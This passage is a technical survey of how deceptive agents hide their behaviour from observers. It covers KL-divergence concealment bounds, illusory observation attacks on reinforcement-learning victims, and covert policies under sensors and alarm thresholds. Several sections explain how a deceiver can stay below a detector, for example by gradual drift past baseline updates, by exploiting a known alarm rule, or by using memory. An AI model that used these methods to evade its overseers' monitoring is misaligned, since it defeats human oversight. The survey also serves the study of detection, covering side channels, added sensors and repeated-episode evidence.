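KL(normal observations and actions ‖ those under attack) ≤ ε.

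The normal distribution is the first argument of the divergence, as in Cachin's definition for hidden messages. When ε = 0, the attack is a perfect illusion, and no test can detect it better than guessing.

A perfect illusion can still reduce the victim's reward. In the paper's smallest example, the environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim has to choose the action that suits the state. An adversary that always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but a victim that counted the reports would see the rarer state twice as often as it should. The perfect illusion always misreports the first state and misreports the second half the time. Each state is then reported as often as it would be without the attack, and the expected reward is 1/6.

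In longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues build a perfect illusion by choosing a false starting state and then generating each later observation from the true transition probabilities, given the victim's actions. The adversary must therefore know the dynamics exactly. If it had only estimated them, every fabricated step would add evidence of the attack, as happens when an attacker estimates the gain.

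The experiments covered four standard simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The victim had a detector trained on unattacked episodes and set to a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. It caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time but caught ε-illusory attacks very rarely. When episodes that raised an alarm were counted as failures for the adversary, ε-illusory attacks did the most damage on average, and the earlier attacks did almost none.

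Detection matters here because making the victim more robust did not help much against large distortions. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the victim's inputs so that small distortions matter less, improved performance under attack by an average of 61 per cent for small distortions and 15 per cent for distortions four times as large. Training against an adversary improved it by 10 and 8 per cent, respectively.

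Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks, after seeing examples of normal operation. They recognised the earlier attacks with high accuracy. Their answers for ε-illusory attacks did not differ significantly from their answers for normal videos, but a study with ten participants could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the definition does. A bound on the KL divergence covers a victim that knows the adversary's policy, but the victim in the tests did not know it and relied on one learned detector. Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε in each task to that detector's sensitivity. They also trained the attacks with a rough, single-sample estimate of the divergence, because an accurate estimate is hard to compute for long sequences of observations. A low detection rate shows that this detector's model of normal behaviour was too coarse,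 and a victim with a better model of the dynamics might do much better.

The victim also receives no separate reward signal during deployment, so it cannot notice that it is doing badly. Franzmeyer and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that rewards in many real tasks arrive too rarely or too late to reveal an attack in time.

### When both sides collect data

For a deceiver that fabricates readings, the outcome depends on how much honest data each side has. Suppose that the record involves one unknown probability, that each side has estimated it from its own honest samples, and that the observer then watches for a long time. The observer knows how many samples the deceiver had but not what estimate they gave:

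| Observer's honest samples, relative to the deceiver's | Error sum of the best test |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 0.98 |
| Equally many | 0.83 |
| 10 times as many | 0.48 |
| 100 times as many | 0.20 |

An observer with no more data than the deceiver can hardly detect the deceiver from one probability. Detection is easier in a large environment, because the deceiver makes an independent error in every probability and the observer can add up the discrepancies. With 1,200 probabilities, an observer with a tenth of the deceiver's data reaches an error sum (false-alarm plus missed-detection probability) of about 0.24. A large environment slows down an observer who does not know the deceiver's method, but it also makes fabrication much harder if the observer has enough time.

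A deceiver can slow the buildup of evidence against it by continuing to learn the dynamics while it deceives, which Rangi and colleagues allow in their model. If each attacked step provides one new honest sample, the expected evidence for one unknown is ½ ln(1 + n/m) instead of n/(2m). With m = 100 and n = 1,000, that is 1.2 nats instead of 5. The total still grows without limit, but slowly enough to allow a long deception.

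A deceiver that only chooses actions gains less from additional data. Knowing the dynamics better brings it closer to the policy with the smallest divergence, but no amount of data can reduce the divergence below that minimum, which is 0.044 nats in the four-state example. With more data, the observer can use a larger share of the evidence this divergence provides, until it does as well as an observer who knew the dynamics from the start.

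## What the observer sees, and whether stationary policies suffice

A concealment guarantee covers only the observations used to compute its divergence. By the data-processing inequality, processing those observations cannot add evidence. A supervisor who reads a weekly summary of the log, or trains a classifier on it, learns no more than the log contained. But supervisors often have other sources, such as invoices or a second camera, and the guarantee does not limit what those reveal.

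### The cost of an extra channel

Side information is anything the observer learns beyond the covered observations. If Y is the covered record and Z is the side information, the chain rule gives

KL(Y and Z) = KL(Y) + average KL(Z given Y),

where the average runs over the records that the deceiver produces. The second term is never negative, and a small first term does nothing to keep it small. It is zero only if, once the observer has Y, the distribution of Z is the same under both policies.

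In the four-state example, adding the actions to the record raises the divergence from 0.044 nats to infinity, because an obedient agent never takes the direct action γ. In one episode out of nine, the observer now sees γ and can declare deception with no risk of a false alarm, whereas without the actions an arrival in s3 justified only mild suspicion. In the other eight, the deceiver takes β as instructed, so the error sum for a single episode only falls from 0.90 to 0.89.

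The divergence stays finite if the reference policy sometimes takes γ too. Suppose it takes γ in 1 per cent of episodes and β in the rest. The divergence is then 0.035 nats if the observer sees only transitions, and the action log adds 0.137 nats. The increase comes entirely from episodes that end in s3, because an episode that ends elsewhere must have used β. The deceiver's policy took γ in 56 per cent of the episodes that end in s3, compared with 9 per cent for the reference policy.

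Side information can expose a deceiver even if the deceiver cannot influence it. Suppose the battery-saving drone flies slowly on 20 per cent of days, compared with 10 per cent for an obedient drone. Flight times alone give the client 0.044 nats per day. Suppose also that strong winds blow on a fifth of days, and that an obedient drone is slow on 46 per cent of windy days but only 1 per cent of calm ones. If the operator's extra slow flights all fall on calm days, a client who also checks the weather report, which the operator cannot change, gets 0.19 nats per day, because wind cannot explain those flights.

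Rewards can act as an extra channel in the same way. Russo and Proutiere, who study attacks that replace a victim's actions, assume that the victim calculates its reward from the state and the action it intended. If the environment reports the reward instead, they add it to the observations and require it to be random, because a fixed reward for each state and action could prove that an action had been replaced.

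### An eavesdropper who sees actions

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Minimizing Information Leakage of Abrupt Changes in Stochastic Systems*, compare an eavesdropper who sees only states with one who also sees actions. An agent controls a system that changes abruptly, such as a building when someone enters it, and tries to hide the change. The agent knows when the change happens and can use one stationary policy before it and another after. Leakage is the evidence rate after the change.

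If the eavesdropper sees states and actions, the leakage is the sum of two averages:

KL(new dynamics ‖ old dynamics) + KL(new policy ‖ old policy).

The agent can remove the second term by keeping the same policy, and a linear program then finds the policy that minimises the first term. If the agent instead switches between two deterministic policies that differ in any state the changed system visits, the leakage is infinite.

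An eavesdropper who sees only states observes the combined effect of the dynamics and the policy. The leakage is never larger than when the eavesdropper also sees actions, and the agent can use its actions to offset the change. However, the best pair of policies is harder to find because the problem is no longer convex in general.

The researchers' two-dimensional linear example shows how much the choice of policy depends on the eavesdropper. At every step after the change, an outside influence pushes the state by 0.5 in one direction and 0.7 in the other, against natural noise of variance one in each. The control acts almost entirely in the second direction, so the agent can cancel the 0.7 but not the 0.5. If the agent also adds noise of variance one to its control, so that no action is conclusive, the leakage in nats per step is:

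| Agent's control after the change | Eavesdropper sees states | Eavesdropper sees states and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Pushes back against the change | 0.12 | 0.62 |

Pushing back halves the leakage to an eavesdropper who sees only states, but raises it by two thirds if the eavesdropper also sees actions. An agent that pushes back because it wrongly assumes its actions are hidden therefore leaks more than if it had left its control alone. Russo and Proutiere note that encryption could greatly reduce the impact of eavesdropping, but that the extra processing time can make it impractical.

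### When someone adds a sensor

Guarantees that rely on gaps in the observer's coverage are the most fragile. In the grid world of Ma and colleagues, each of the three sensors covers only part of the map. A sensor detects an agent in its own cell with probability 0.8, and the probability falls by 0.05 for each unit of distance and by a further 0.1 or 0.2 in cells that offer cover. It never detects an agent outside its range, so the observer has no direct evidence of a deceiver's movements through cells outside every sensor's range.

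Suppose that a deceiver passes through one such cell in 90 per cent of its runs and an obedient agent does so in 1 per cent. The observer then installs a sensor that detects an agent in that cell with probability 0.55. A detection is 90 times as probable under the deceiver's policy, which gives a log-likelihood ratio of 4.5 nats. If the rest of the record favours neither policy, that one reading exceeds the alarm threshold of 3 used in the published experiment. The deceiver's probability of triggering the alarm is now about 50 per cent, above the plan's limit of 20 per cent.

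The deceiver cannot plan for this unless it knows where a sensor might appear. The observer, however, can use the deceiver's planning method to find gaps in its own sensing. Ma and colleagues suggest that an observer could compute a covert policy for its current sensors, treat it as a counterexample, and improve the sensors until that policy no longer works.

### Why stationary policies can suffice

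What the observer sees also determines how complicated the deceiver's policy has to be. Karabag and colleagues prove that when the observer sees the states and the reference policy is stationary, any policy that completes the deceiver's task with the required probability can be replaced by a stationary one that also does so and produces no more total evidence.

Their argument treats every mixture of actions at a state as a single action. It measures the divergence between the next-state distribution this action produces and the one the reference policy produces. This divergence depends only on the current state and the mixture, because the observer sees the state and the reference policy is the same on every visit. The deceiver then minimises the expected sum of these divergences, and its chance of success depends only on its expected residence times. Those times are finite wherever the deceiver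 may depart from the reference policy, so a stationary policy can reproduce them.

Convexity removes any remaining reason to vary the mixture between visits. In the repeated version of the four-state example, a deceiver that reaches s3 with probability 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 in the second produces 0.154 nats. Reaching it with probability 0.2 in both rounds gives the same expected number of arrivals but produces 0.089 nats.

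Stationary policies in this proof can still depend on some of the past, because the state includes progress on both tasks. The grid-world deceiver's policy is therefore stationary, even though the deceiver obeys until it has visited the yellow cell and then drifts towards the red one. It does not need to remember anything else, such as how suspicious its behaviour has been so far.

Russo and Proutiere obtain a similar result for an attacker who must keep a discounted bound on the information rate under a cap. A stationary policy is again optimal, though it generally has to be randomized. In both cases, the constraint or objective is an average of costs that each depend only on the current state and action.

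If the reference policy varies over time, the same move is easier to detect at some times than at others, so the deceiver needs a clock. Suppose the reference policy alternates between β and α in the repeated four-state example. An agent without a clock could not follow that policy. A deceiver with a clock can use γ only in the β rounds, when an honest agent might also reach s3.

Karabag and colleagues assume a stationary reference policy because one that changes over time would increase the number of states. A 20-by-20 grid has 400 positions. If the reference policy differs at each of 100 steps, the planner must consider 40,000 combinations of position and time. The growth is much smaller if the policies repeat. A patrol with one policy for the day and another for the night needs only 800 combinations, provided the deceiver knows which policy is in force.

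### Why a detection limit rewards memory

Ma and colleagues prove that a policy with memory can earn more than any memoryless policy when the probability of detection is limited. Their example has two states and two actions, heads and tails. In state 1, heads earns a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while tails earns nothing and moves it to state 2. In state 2, heads has a 50% chance of returning the agent to state 1, which earns a reward of 1, and tails keeps it in state 2. An obedient agent picks heads or tails with equal probability.

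The deceiver starts in state 1 and acts twice. The observer sees its actions but not its states and raises the alarm after two heads. Let the detection limit be 0.05. A memoryless deceiver must use the same probability p of heads whenever it is in state 1, so it produces two heads with probability p², and p can be at most √0.05, or 0.224. In state 2 it can safely choose heads, because its first action must have been tails. Its expected reward is

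p + p² + (1 − p)/2 = 0.224 + 0.050 + 0.388 = 0.66.

A deceiver that knows which step it is on can do better by always choosing heads first and then choosing heads again with probability 0.05. Its detection probability is also 0.05, but its expected reward is 1.05.

Some of this gain comes from a weakness in the alarm rule, which raises no alarm when heads is followed by tails. The second deceiver produces that sequence 95 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an obedient agent. The KL divergence of the observed actions from honest ones is 1.19 nats for this deceiver and 0.74 for the memoryless one. An informed observer's best test has an error sum of 0.30 against this deceiver and 0.47 against the memoryless one.

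The rule also differs from the likelihood-ratio test in Ma and colleagues' own definition of a covert policy, but the theorem's conclusion still holds under that test for some thresholds. Suppose the alarm sounds when a sequence is more than twice as probable under the deceiver's policy as under the reference. Each sequence has probability one quarter under the reference, so the deceiver cannot give any sequence a probability above one half. The best memoryless policy then earns 1.35, and the best policy with a clock earns 1.5.

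In this two-step example, the only useful thing to remember is the step number. If the state included it, the better policy would be memoryless. For longer runs, the proof uses a policy that also counts how many heads it has produced. Either of two causes is enough to make such a count necessary.

One is the limit on detection. Suppose the four-state example is repeated for three rounds, and the observer sees every state and raises the alarm if the agent reaches s3 at least twice. The probability of detection is again limited to 0.05. A deceiver with only a clock can expect at most about 1.05 arrivals in s3. A deceiver that remembers its earlier rounds can take γ in the first round, take it again in the second with probability 0.05, and take it in the third only if it did so in the second. Otherwise it takes α, which never leads to s3. It can expect 1.10 arrivals with the same probability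 of detection, because a third arrival doesn't raise that probability once the second has set off the alarm. Under a cap on total evidence, every departure adds to the total, however many came before it.

The other cause is partial observation, which makes memory useful to the deceiver even when concealment is measured by KL divergence. Suppose the repeated example lasts ten rounds and the observer learns only whether the agent reached s3 at least once. A deceiver can take β until it reaches s3 and then take γ in every remaining round. The observer's record has the same distribution as it would for an obedient agent, so the divergence is zero, but the deceiver averages 4.1 arrivals and an obedient agent averages 1. A deceiver that knew only the round number could not average more than 1 without producing some evidence, because it would not know whether it had already reached s3, after which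 further arrivals do not change the record. If the observer began to record every arrival, the total evidence against the deceiver with memory would rise from zero to 8 nats.

Searching over policies with memory is intractable, so Ma and colleagues test only memoryless ones. Even among these, their method may find only a local optimum. The best deceiver may therefore lose less reward through concealment than they report, and a supervisor who used the same search to evaluate a set of sensors might underestimate what a deceiver could gain.

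### When the environment or the instructions change

The deceiver's plan is optimal for one environment and one reference policy. Ma and colleagues tested plans in environments that differed from the one the deceiver planned for. In their grid world, an agent slips to each side of its intended cell with a fixed probability. A policy planned for a slip probability of 0.1 had a detection probability of 9 per cent, but this rose to 29 per cent, over the limit of 20 per cent, when the actual slip probability was 0.05. For a policy planned for a slip probability of 0.15, the detection probability rose to 33 per cent.

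Policies stayed within the limit when the environment was noisier than they were planned for. Ma and colleagues suggest that additional noise may help concealment, but they leave to future work whether this holds outside their grid world. A cautious deceiver that cannot predict the noise would plan for the lowest plausible level.

Bad timing also makes a sudden change easier to detect. In the linear example above, suppose the eavesdropper sees only states and the agent counteracts the change too late. Each step of delay adds 0.12 nats, so ten steps add 1.2. Acting ten steps too early adds the same amount, because the agent is then correcting for an influence that is not there yet. Russo and Proutiere assume that the agent knows exactly when the change occurs and leave removing this assumption to future work.

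New instructions create a similar problem. If a supervisor replaces β with α in the repeated four-state example, any agent that continues to take β reaches s3, which α rules out, in about a tenth of its rounds. A deceiver that hears of the change at once can switch to the new policy and produce no further evidence, although the evidence from its earlier departures remains. An agent that hears of it late, whether deceptive or honest, may reach s3 while following the old instructions perfectly, and a supervisor who does not allow for communication delays will accuse both kinds of agent.

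Gradual change in the environment is harder for the observer to handle. The CUSUM detector described earlier tests for a deceiver that reaches s3 in 14.5 per cent of rounds, against an honest rate of 10 per cent. With a threshold of 4.7, it gives a false alarm about once every 10,000 rounds. If the environment drifts until honest agents reach s3 in 13 per cent of rounds, the detector's score tends to rise even without deception, and an honest agent triggers an alarm in under 1,000 rounds on average.

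The observer can avoid these false alarms by updating its baseline, but a patient deceiver can exploit the updates. Suppose the observer compares each block of 1,000 rounds with the previous block. A deceiver can then raise the probability of s3 from 10 to 14.5 per cent over nine blocks, half a percentage point at a time, without any single rise exceeding 0.4 standard errors. Comparison with the original block would show a difference of about three standard errors, but not whether the agent or the environment had changed. A trusted second agent in the same environment would provide the missing side information, because drift in the environment would show up in both agents' records.

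## Repeated episodes and observers that learn

A deceiver that stays hidden in one episode may still give itself away over many, because the evidence from independent episodes adds up.

In the four-state example, the deceiver reaches s3 with probability 0.2 and an obedient agent does so with probability 0.1. An observer of several episodes only has to count the arrivals in s3, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both ordinary states. The test with the smallest error sum raises the alarm when more than about 14.5 per cent of the episodes end in s3:

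| Episodes | Total evidence (nats) | Pinsker's bound on error sum | Arrivals that trigger the alarm | False alarm | Miss | Actual error sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 45 | 2.0 | 0 | 7 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 0 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 8.9 | 0 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

After 45 episodes, the observer still makes a fair number of errors, but Pinsker's inequality no longer guarantees any. The error sum falls from 0.9 after one episode to about 0.15 after 100. If deception and obedience were equally likely beforehand, the observer would then be wrong less than 8 per cent of the time.

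To stay hidden for the whole series, the deceiver has to spread its evidence over all the episodes. A limit of 0.01 nats over 100 episodes leaves 0.0001 nats for each, which lets the probability of s3 rise only from 0.1 to about 0.104. In a single episode, the same 0.01 nats would allow a rise to about 0.145, a difference that follows from the square-root law. Over 100 episodes, the deceiver gains 0.4 extra arrivals on average, compared with ten if it ignored the limit and kept the probability at 0.2.

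Repetition can also help the deceiver hide. Suppose it needs to reach s3 on one particular day out of 100 and obeys on the other 99. If it takes γ on that day, an observer who knows which day to check has an error sum of 0.1. An observer who considers every day equally likely has an error sum of 0.88, because an obedient agent reaches s3 about ten times in 100 days, so one extra arrival is hard to notice.

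A deceiver can also exploit a fixed alarm rule that the observer has announced. If the alarm sounds at 15 arrivals, the deceiver can take γ in 14 episodes and α in the rest, gaining four arrivals over an obedient agent's average without triggering the alarm. However, an obedient agent finishes with exactly 14 arrivals only about 5 per cent of the time, so an observer who knew the plan could check for exactly 14 arrivals and detect it every time, with a false alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

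### When more data supports a wrong conclusion

Repeated episodes help an observer only if it interprets the agent's behaviour correctly. Many observers want to learn what an agent values, which they can do with inverse reinforcement learning. This method searches for a reward function that would explain the agent's recorded behaviour. A reward function describes what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state and action. Liu and colleagues gave their observer a short list of candidate reward functions, but inverse reinforcement learning does not need such a list.

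In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) argue that methods designed to hide an agent's aim along a single path reveal it over many paths. They also show that random behaviour alone does not hide a reward function, using a method that Paruchuri and others introduced in 2006. In that method, the agent acts as randomly as it can while still earning a required reward, so its probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value.

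Suppose such an agent chooses among three targets worth 3, 2 and 1, with weights proportional to exp(0.1 × value). It visits them 36.7, 33.2 and 30.1 per cent of the time. After ten visits, an observer could hardly tell this from an even split. After about 2,500 visits, the gaps between neighbouring frequencies are about two standard errors, so the observer will probably rank the targets correctly.

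Chirra and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action in each state and assumes the agent favours better actions in the exponential pattern. The reward function this observer recovers ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds for any required reward above what an agent would earn by acting uniformly at random.

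They also give a bound for an observer with a limited number of recorded paths. The bound depends on the size of a set they define as all stochastic policies, which is infinite, so the bound gives no usable number. Their experiments are more informative. In three test environments, an observer with only ten recorded paths usually found a reward function whose best policy earned nearly as much as the true optimum.

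Their own method makes the agent meet the required reward but also visit low-value places as if they mattered. The table shows how closely the rewards that the observer recovered correlated with the true ones, where a lower figure means better concealment. The rival method adds noise to the agent's learning:

| Environment | Rival method | Misleading paths | Misleading visit frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
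| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four Rooms grid | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Frozen Lake grid | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The version based on paths did slightly better than the rival method, and the version based on visit frequencies did much worse. Neither version has a proven limit on what an observer can learn.

Chirra and colleagues also tried two observers that knew about the deception. Both sorted the agent's visits into clusters and assumed that one cluster showed its real interests. One observer chose the most visited cluster, and the other chose a cluster at random. Both recovered the reward less well than an observer who took the behaviour at face value. An observer who knows the method might still do better by rerunning the planner on candidate reward functions, which neither of these observers tried.

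In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) give the observer far more data. They simulate a network of five machines, where one or two do the real work and the others are decoys. The observer is an adversary who records 500 runs of 500 steps each, infers the machines' rewards, and attacks the machine that seems most important. They test three inference methods and report detailed results for one that uses a neural network.

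Without deception, this adversary attacked a real machine in at least 99 of 100 simulations. When the system's policy imitated one in which a chosen decoy mattered most, the adversary attacked that decoy in all 100, and the system kept about 99.9 per cent of its reward. Trying to mislead the adversary in any direction, rather than towards a chosen decoy, was less reliable. With one real machine, a moderate weight on deception reduced the number of correct attacks to zero and the reward by about 2 per cent, but more than doubling the weight raised the number of correct attacks to 42.

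The 500 runs did not help the adversary because it assumed that the machines' behaviour showed what they valued. With more runs, it would have measured the behaviour more precisely, which would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Kim and colleagues' theorems limit how much reward the system loses through deception, but not the adversary's chance of finding the real machine.

That chance could rise quickly if the adversary received feedback. Suppose only one machine is real, it is the same machine throughout, and the adversary learns after each attack whether it hit a decoy. The adversary will then find the real machine after at most four failed attacks, whatever the system does to mislead it. Kim and colleagues leave for future work adversaries that expect deception and react to it.

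### An observer that retrains after every episode

Cao and colleagues study an observer that does receive feedback. A deceptive agent crosses a grid to one of five possible goals. When the agent has completed between 40 and 60 per cent of its path, the observer gives a probability for each goal. After the episode, the observer learns the true goal and the full path and uses them to update its model, and the agent learns the observer's probabilities.

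The observer is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a path one position at a time. Cao and colleagues first trained it on honest agents' shortest paths, then ran series of 400 episodes and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They report results for 49×49 and 100×100 grids, although they write in their appendix that all the experiments used the smaller size.

Fixed methods, including the ambiguity model of Liu and colleagues, worked fairly well at first because the observer had seen only honest paths. They became steadily less effective as the observer learned, and by the last episode it recognised the true goal early in the path. An agent that adjusted its policy after every episode also became less effective, because each adjustment responded to a model that the observer was about to update.

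The most successful planner made the same adjustments, but every two episodes it also used feedback from both to revise the starting point for those adjustments. Throughout the series, it kept the probability that the observer assigned to the true goal lower than any other method, though its paths were slightly longer.

In a pursuit test, this planner slowed the observer's progress but did not stop it. Cao and colleagues tested the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 episodes, with 100 trials for each combination. Pirates headed for the goal that the observer considered most likely and tried to intercept the agent. The capture rate rose with the number of earlier episodes for every method, but most slowly for the adaptive planner.

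After each episode, the observer learns the deceiver's true goal, and the deceiver learns the probabilities the observer assigned to the possible goals. Both sides benefit, but neither can count on this information in practice. Someone who watches a delivery van can often learn its destination once it arrives, but a deceiver's goal may never become public. The deceiver's feedback is harder to justify, because a robber has no reason to tell a cash truck which destination he suspected. Without that feedback, the planner could not make the adjustments that distinguish it from the fixed methods. The observer also takes only one training step after each episode, using only the latest path, and might learn much faster if it retrained on its full records.

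Whether the true goal stays the same throughout a series also matters, but the description of the experiments is ambiguous about this. In one sentence, the goal changes at random between episodes, while in another, each run seems to keep a single goal and starting point. The agent's policy takes only the agent's position as input, which fits a constant goal better.

If the goal is constant, the observer can predict it without looking at the path, by counting past goals and applying Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary visit to each of the five goals. This gives the true goal a probability of 84 per cent after 20 episodes and 99 per cent after 400. No route could prevent this, so the low probabilities in the experiment would show mainly that the network learned slowly.

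If the agent draws a new goal for every episode, the observer can learn nothing about the next goal from past ones and has to learn how paths relate to goals. If the agent's method is fixed, the observer can learn the path distribution for each goal from enough labelled paths. It then knows as much as if the agent had disclosed the method, and its accuracy stops improving. For two equally likely goals whose path distributions differ by 0.02 nats, the earlier limit of 55 per cent correct guesses holds however many episodes the observer has seen. The limit does not hold if the goal stays constant, because 0.02 nats per episode add up to 2 nats after 100 episodes.

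Cao and colleagues prove two theorems about their planner, but neither bounds the probability that the observer identifies the goal. One shows that lowering the observer's stated probability for the true goal also lowers its real belief, assuming the two always move in the same direction. The other shows that the planner's updates can account for the observer's next training step. Its proof covers a planner that revises its starting point after every episode. But in the experiments, such a planner performed about as badly as one that made only the simple adjustments, so the theorem does not seem to explain the planner's success.

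### What a secret is worth in the long run

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a player can gain from a secret that never changes in an endlessly repeated game. Chance picks a state at the start, with probabilities that both players know, and only one player, the deceiver, learns it. Both players then choose actions each round and see all past actions, but the other player, the observer, does not see the payoffs. The deceiver's gain is the observer's loss, and both care only about their long-run average payoff.

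Suppose valuable stock lies in depot A or depot B with equal probability and never moves. Each night the deceiver visits one depot and the observer guards one. The deceiver earns 1 if it visits the depot with the stock while the observer guards the other, and 0 otherwise. Each morning the observer learns which depot the deceiver visited but not whether anything is missing.

If the game lasted one night, the deceiver would go to the stock and earn 0.5 on average. If it did this every night, the observer would learn from the first visit where the stock was, and the deceiver would earn nothing after that. If it instead tossed a coin each night to choose a depot, its visits would reveal nothing and it would earn 0.25 a night forever.

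Let p be the observer's belief that the state is A, and let u(p) be the most that the deceiver can guarantee per round if it ignores what it knows. In the depot game, u(p) = p(1 − p). Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the long-run value of the game as the concavification of u, written cav u(p), which is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. It is also the solution of

cav u(p) = max Σ wᵢ u(pᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢ pᵢ = p.

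Here the deceiver sends one signal at the start, which changes the observer's belief to pᵢ with probability wᵢ, and then ignores its private information. The constraint comes from Bayes' rule, which requires the observer's average belief after the signal to equal its belief before it. In the depot game, u is already concave, so no signal helps the deceiver and the long-run value is 0.25.

In other games, the deceiver does better by revealing part of the secret. Suppose states A and B are again equally likely, and the observer can prepare for either one or stay flexible. The deceiver gains 4 if the observer prepares for the wrong state and nothing if it prepares for the right one. If the observer stays flexible, the deceiver gains 2 from a move that suits the state and loses 2 from the opposite move.

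In the long run, a deceiver earns nothing by ignoring the state, because the observer stays flexible, and nothing by always making the move that suits the state, because the observer soon learns the state and prepares for it. The deceiver does better if it starts with a signal that names the true state three times in four, and then always makes the move that suits the named state. It earns 1 per round whichever way the observer responds. If the observer prepares for the named state, it is wrong a quarter of the time, and the deceiver earns 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the observer stays flexible, the deceiver earns 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

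The table compares these two games with a third, in which one of the depots has an alarm. The deceiver must visit a depot every night and loses 1 if it visits the one with the alarm while the observer guards it:

| Game | Best result in a single round | Long run, secret ignored | Long run, secret used every round | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in one depot | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
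| Observer prepares or stays flexible | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm in one depot | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Over many repeated episodes, the deceiver can keep using only the information that it can reveal without losing its advantage. For example, it can avoid the depot with the alarm every night, because the observer gains nothing by working out why, but it cannot keep visiting the stock, because that advantage depends on the observer's ignorance.

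The reason is that, with two equally likely states, the actions can reveal at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about the state on average over the whole game. Every round in which the deceiver's behaviour depends on the state uses up some of this. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality imply that the best average payoff over n rounds exceeds cav u(p) by at most √(0.69/(2n)). This bound is about 0.06 for 100 rounds and 0.006 for 10,000.

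In the depot game, the deceiver can still exploit a known last night, when it no longer matters what the observer learns. By tossing a coin each night for 99 nights and going to the stock on the last, it raises its average over the 100 nights to 0.2525. The bound limits any plan's average to about 0.31.

The bound assumes that the observer knows the deceiver's strategy and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) point out that the observer's strategy in Aumann and Maschler's work does not need this knowledge. It responds to the payoffs that the latest round would have produced in each possible state and works against every strategy of the deceiver. Keeping its strategy secret therefore gives the deceiver no lasting advantage when only long-run average payoffs matter.

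Castellon Koltun and colleagues extend part of the theorem to other payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, such as whether successes exceed a certain frequency. An observer who knows the deceiver's strategy can still hold the deceiver to cav u(p), and the deceiver still needs to reveal information only once, at the start. However, the observer may have no single strategy that works against every deceiver. In such games, the deceiver can benefit indefinitely from hiding its strategy. The extension does not cover discounted payoffs.

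A secret is worth more to the deceiver if it changes. If the stock moved to a random depot every night, earlier visits would reveal nothing about its current position, and the deceiver could earn 0.5 each time. Renault studied secrets that change according to a Markov chain. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) reports that he proved the infinitely repeated game still has a value and described that value in a form very close to Aumann and Maschler's.

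The result also depends on what the observer sees of past actions. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives the theorem for an observer who receives only a signal about each round. In that case, the deceiver can use its secret in every round as long as the signals look the same in every state. If the observer never learned which depot the deceiver had visited, the deceiver could go to the stock every night and earn 0.5.

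*Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players* proves that when everyone sees all past actions, the deceiver earns the same against a series of short-lived observers as against one equally patient long-lived observer. A security firm can therefore send a new guard to the depots every night without helping the deceiver, as long as each guard reads the log of earlier visits. If the firm kept no log, the deceiver could earn 0.5 from every new guard.
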